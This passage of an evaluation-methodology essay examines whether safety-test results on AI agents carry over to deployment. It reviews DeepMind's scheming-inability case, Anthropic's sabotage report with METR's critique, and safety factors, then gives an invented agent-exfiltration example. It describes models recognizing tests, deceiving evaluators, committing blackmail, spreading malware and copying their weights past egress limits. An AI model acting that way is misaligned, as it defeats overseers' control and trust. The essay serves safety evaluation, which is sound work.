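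Outside investigators may be able to fill some of these gaps. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its staff and transcripts, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, but METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers a different document and is based on that document alone. Most of the analysis of the four Claude incidents so far comes from Anthropic, which trained the models.

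## How to build and attack a transfer argument

In July 2026 Anthropic inferred from its models' writing that the models had believed the internet was a simulation. It withdrew that inference in September. A weak step like this is easier to find when an argument lists every step separately. Exam designers and people who certify dangerous machinery both have methods for listing steps this way, and AI developers have begun to borrow them.

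### Stating each step

Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational testing, developed an argument-based approach to validity from the early 1990s. On this approach a test is not valid in itself. Only a particular interpretation of its scores, for a particular use, can be valid, so the tester should write down each step from the score to the use and defend it. For a driving test, the steps are roughly these:

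1. *Scoring.* The examiner's marks correctly record how the candidate drove.
2. *Generalization.* The candidate would have driven about as well on another day and another route.
3. *Extrapolation.* The candidate drives about as well with no examiner in the car.
4. *Decision.* Somebody who drives that well should have a license.

Each step needs its own evidence. A second examiner can check the marks, and repeat tests can support the generalization, but neither would expose a driver who speeds when alone. In a test of an AI agent, a transfer argument mostly concerns extrapolation. Another 10,000 runs in the same mock environment would give a more precise rate for that environment, but no more evidence that the rate holds in the real setting.

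In a safety case, engineers similarly state a claim, give the evidence for it, and write out the argument that connects the two. They then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. Suppose the claim is that an agent will not steal a file, and the evidence is a set of transcripts in which it never does. A log of the agent stealing the file would rebut the claim directly. If the agent had falsified the transcripts, the evidence would be unreliable. If it had recognized the test, the transcripts could be accurate and still fail to support the claim. Most objections to mock results are of this last kind, so checking the data more carefully does not answer them.

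### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They describe the result in Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. With H for severe harm, S for stealth as good as the best humans' and A for basic situational awareness, the argument runs:

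H requires both S and A.
The model lacks S, or it lacks A.
Therefore the model will not cause H.

Situational awareness here means that the model can work out and use facts about its own deployment. The argument doesn't require showing that the model has good goals, which would be harder. Its logic is valid, so a critic can only attack its two premises.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied the same reasoning to a newer model, which solved 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness and 1 of 4 in stealth. In one stealth challenge, the agent handles customer support tickets and can work faster by breaking rules, but loses points if an occasional check catches it. In one awareness challenge, the agent must notice that a settings file limits the length of its output and change the file to finish its task.

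Outside testers had also found that Gemini 3 Pro was substantially inclined to deceive in limited circumstances, and Google's experts thought such situations could occasionally come up in real use. Google's argument from the tests to deployment was that this inclination was nevertheless "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm", because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

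The low scores give the argument from inability some support. Fooling an occasional check on support tickets is presumably easier than sabotaging an AI company unnoticed, so the "even easier" argument applies. But the four stealth challenges cover only a few of the ways to avoid notice, and the model solved one of them. The inference also assumes that the model was trying. Google looked for deliberate failure with automated checks and by reading transcripts, and found none, though in some transcripts the model clearly recognized that the environment was artificial. On one stealth challenge, Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower than the older Gemini 2.5 models. There may be an innocent reason, but anyone arguing from inability should explain why the newer model did worse.

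Barrett and colleagues focus on the other premise, that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues call this an intuitive analogy and offer two counterexamples in which nobody at the company was hiding anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a bad software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

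The examples show that a single change can get past ordinary controls and do great damage. Whether they refute the premise depends on what "severe" means, which the safety case did not define. The reviewers chose a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties, by which CrowdStrike counts as severe but Knight Capital does not. DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harms as ones that significantly harm humanity, and neither event comes close to that. So the objection refutes the broad claim that an unstealthy model can't do billions of dollars of damage, but leaves open a narrower claim about disasters that would take a long secret campaign.

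The reviewers also could not tell where the case was supposed to apply. It covered "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not specify whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory, or what date or finding would make the case invalid. An end point matters because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to improve some of them.

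Google has since addressed part of this. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the risk from a model's stealth and situational awareness as acceptable while those abilities are below a set level. Once a model reaches that level, Google has to assess the remaining risk, and may consider the model's tendencies and the safeguards around it. The inability argument therefore no longer works once a model's scores reach that level. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro are a year old and can't support a claim about a later Gemini model. The incidents of summer 2026 also weaken the premise about stealth, because Claude Mythos 5 got malicious software onto 15 outside systems without being especially stealthy, although the damage was far from severe.

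### Anthropic's sabotage report and its reviewers

In its pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Its three main claims were that the model was unreliable on complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The case therefore relied on alignment as well as inability. Anthropic then worked through nine routes to catastrophe, including one in which the model copies its own weights to an outside server.

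Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were estimating the existing risk, not arguing that it met a level fixed in advance. In Kane's terms, the report leaves out the decision step.

The case for applying the test results to deployment rests on a claim, made in an appendix, that the behavior of Anthropic's past models had "not changed in major, safety-relevant ways" between internal testing and various kinds of deployment, including high-stakes ones. The argument is that earlier models, especially Claude Sonnet 3.7, behaved in deployment much as they had in tests, and that Opus 4 was similar enough to Sonnet 3.7 for the same to hold.

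This is better evidence than another mock test would be, because it compares tests with real use. For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had monitoring data, user complaints and the work of outside researchers who had looked for bad behavior. It reasoned that people affected by serious incidents would report many of them, even where it was not monitoring. People would report a model that deleted their files, but they are less likely to notice one that quietly does poor safety research. Anthropic also acknowledged that its argument might miss a model with dangerous goals that had not yet met a situation in which acting on them made sense, but it thought this would require implausibly strong awareness and reasoning.

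METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not consistently recognize tests and adjust its behavior without showing this in its written reasoning. METR replied that recognizing a test may be simple enough to need no written reasoning, and that training could teach a model to do it by something like instinct. If so, the lack of suspicious remarks in the written reasoning is much weaker evidence than Anthropic thought.

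The review also turned up a mistaken premise. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalized the model for writing down bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible, then investigated further, found that it may not have been, and revised parts of its report. An outsider who read only the finished argument could hardly have discovered this. METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers with employees, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

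Anthropic reported that Opus 4's behavior changed little when the model showed awareness of being tested, which it did in about 5 percent of the automated audit conversations. Anthropic's blackmail study also fits poorly with this account. In that study, the same model committed blackmail far more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was a test. Belief may not have caused this gap, but the gap is too large to assume that recognizing a test makes no difference.

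The alignment evidence was in some doubt, so METR's agreement rested largely on the model's limited abilities and on experience with earlier models. Both reasons are weaker for newer models. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes, while Mythos 5 pursued a plan through 1,881 actions. Opus 4.6 also did far better than Opus 4 in the self-replication experiment by Air and colleagues.

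Anthropic had planned for this by listing findings that would reopen the argument. Two models released before the report was final, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, already fell outside its scope, partly because both recognized tests more often. Anthropic later wrote a separate report for Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed two versions of it. The pre-release audits gave no warning of the incidents that followed in summer 2026. These incidents don't refute the conclusion about Opus 4, which was a much weaker model. But Anthropic can no longer claim that its models' behavior has never changed in major ways between testing and real use, so a new case would need to replace that claim.

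### Safety factors and the European standard

If a mock result might be too low, evaluators could simply raise it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose multiplying the failure rate p seen in a simulation by a safety factor n:

estimated real rate = p × n.

Reid and colleagues recommend a small factor n for a well-checked simulation of a simple environment and a larger one for a complex environment. Engineers similarly design a cable to hold several times its expected load, but they have broken many cables in testing and know how much the breaking point varies. In Reid and colleagues' method, n depends on the evaluator's confidence in the simulation, which is what is in dispute.

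The formula also fails when the agent never misbehaved, since zero times any factor is zero. An evaluator can instead multiply the highest rate that is still plausible after N trials without misbehavior. At 95 percent confidence this is about 3/N, so after 3,000 such trials the rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent.

A track record could justify a particular factor. OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4 by replaying old conversations, and in the worst case the real rate was 21 times the forecast. If a new kind of misbehavior were, in effect, a random draw from the same population as those 20, its ratio of real to forecast rate would have a 1 in 21 chance of being higher than all 20 earlier ratios, so a factor of 21 would be enough about 95 percent of the time. This justification covers only chat misbehavior forecast by that method, and nobody has even one such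 ratio for weight theft.

Real rates can also be lower than mock ones. Taken at face value, a comparison of AISI's runs on the open internet with Anthropic's replica would put Mythos 5's real rate at about a quarter of its mock rate. If a model behaves perfectly until it is certain that it has been deployed, no factor is large enough to turn its mock rate into its real one.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to run evaluations with high scientific and technical rigor, including external validity, which means that the tests are calibrated well enough for their results to stand in for the model's behavior outside the test environment. They also agree to limit the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by failing on purpose. The Code does not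 specify how to show external validity. It sets no minimum correlation or safety factor, so each developer has to make its own argument. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that signing is voluntary but that regulators presume a developer who follows the Code is complying with the EU's AI Act. That gives developers a strong incentive to sign and regulators a reason to ask for the argument in writing.

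### An illustration: Tern at Norwood

In the example argument below, the company, its agent and its test results are invented, but the studies used to attack the argument are real.

A company called Norwood wants to use its new coding agent, Tern, in its own offices for 90 days. Tern will do about 50,000 jobs for 300 engineers, with the permissions of whichever engineer it is helping. Tern's weights fill 2,000 gigabytes on separate servers, and two employees must approve any access to them. Norwood claims that Tern will not copy its weights to a machine outside the company during those 90 days.

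Norwood built a replica of its network with a dummy weight file. In 3,000 runs, Tern came across a way to send the file out but never tried to use it. When Norwood told it to send the file, it succeeded 60 percent of the time, so inability does not explain why it never tried in those runs.

Even if all four premises hold, "will not" is too strong. The record leaves room for an attempt rate of 0.1 percent per opportunity. If one real job in 1,000 accidentally exposes the weights, Tern will have about 50 opportunities, and at that rate the chance of at least one attempt is

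1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%.

With a safety factor of 21, the same calculation gives 65 percent. Norwood's decision could depend entirely on a safety factor it cannot justify, so it has to examine the premises themselves.

*Same task.* Norwood assumes that sending out the dummy file involves the same choices as sending out the real one. Its best evidence is that Tern used the same tools and permissions in the replica as it will have in the offices. However, each test involved one agent, while Norwood will often run hundreds of copies of Tern at once. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a group of agents can do what none of them could do alone. If Norwood can't answer this objection, it can only make a claim about a single copy of Tern working alone. That claim could be enough if Norwood prevented the copies from exchanging messages, though OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated from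 one another.

*Harmless differences.* Norwood ran its previous agent in both the replica and the offices, and it got around blocked permissions about equally often in each. Paired results like these are the best evidence available for this premise, although they concern a milder offense and an older agent. The most serious objection comes from Anthropic's reruns of Opus 4.7, in which a notice forbidding access made the model much less likely to engage with a real company's system. If every server in Norwood's replica carries such a notice and many of its real servers don't, the clean record supports a claim only about servers with notices. Putting the same notices on the real servers would be easier than changing the test.

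*Same conduct.* To check whether Tern was behaving well only because it suspected a test, Norwood reran some scenarios with a statement that the network was live. Tern still did not try to copy its weights. This supports the transfer argument if Tern believed the statement, but a model that waits until it is certain the setting is real would have reason to doubt it. Such a model could also suspect a test without writing that down, as METR pointed out about Opus 4. The reruns therefore support only the claim that Tern will not try to copy its weights while it has any doubt that the setting is real.

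More runs in the replica can't restore the wider claim, so Norwood needs a separate argument that Tern would fail if it tried to get the file out. Anthropic relied partly on such an argument for Opus 4, citing limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access, though it had not directly tested whether the model could get past them. Suppose Norwood limits each engineer's account to 10 gigabytes of outgoing data a day. One copy of Tern would need 200 days to send the whole file, which is longer than the deployment, but 300 copies working together would need only 16 hours. Norwood therefore has to limit the outgoing data of the company as a whole, and it should have a team of agents attack that limit, with instructions to get the dummy file out by any route.

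*Representative conditions.* Norwood took its test jobs from the records of its previous agent, much as OpenAI replays old conversations, and added an exposed weight file to each. The mix of jobs is therefore realistic for the old agent, but engineers may give Tern longer and harder work, including tasks with no permitted solution. Anthropic's audits had a similar gap before the incidents of summer 2026. If the objection stands, the claim covers only the kinds of work the previous agent did. Norwood could restrict Tern to that work at first and test it again before allowing other kinds of work.

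Even if Norwood answers none of these objections, it can still claim that a single copy of Tern will probably not try to send out its weights when it is doing familiar work on servers with notices and is unsure whether its surroundings are real. This claim is much weaker than the original, but Norwood can use it to work out which safeguards have to cover the remaining cases.

Small doubts also add up. If Norwood is 90 percent confident in each premise, its confidence that all four are true is between 60 and 90 percent, depending on how much the doubts overlap. Tern might still behave well if a premise were false, but the clean record would no longer be a good reason to expect it.

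### If Tern had copied the file

Now suppose that Tern had sent out the dummy file in 12 of the 3,000 runs. The original claim would fail whether or not the four premises hold, because it depends on a clean record. Even one such run would show that Tern's training did not remove, in every setting, the behavior Norwood hoped to rule out.

Predicting that Tern will do this in the offices depends on the same premises as the reassuring claim did. If the rate of 12 in 3,000, or 0.4 percent, carried over to the offices, 50 real opportunities would give an 18 percent chance of at least one attempt. Norwood's engineers could object that Tern knew the file was a dummy, that the scenario pushed it toward theft, or that no real job would look like that. These objections are defeaters too, and they need evidence just as objections to a clean record do. Anthropic raised this kind of objection in its July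 defense of Mythos 5, and the company's own experiments undermined that defense.

Norwood could test its engineers' defense by rerunning the 12 cases from just before Tern acted, with clear evidence that the server is real. If Tern still sends the file, the defense fails. If it stops, Norwood has learned that Tern holds back when it is certain the server is real. But Tern may not be certain in the offices, and a model that steals only what it believes is fake can still steal something real by mistake.

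The two results also need different amounts of proof because mistakes about them have different consequences. If Norwood wrongly dismisses the 12 thefts, it may lose control of its weights, but if it wrongly believes them, it loses some weeks of Tern's work. So it can reasonably delay deployment on evidence too weak to establish that Tern is dangerous. If it retrains Tern and then gets 3,000 clean runs in the same replica, it should keep the 12 thefts in the record and build new scenarios, because Tern may have learned to behave well only in that replica.
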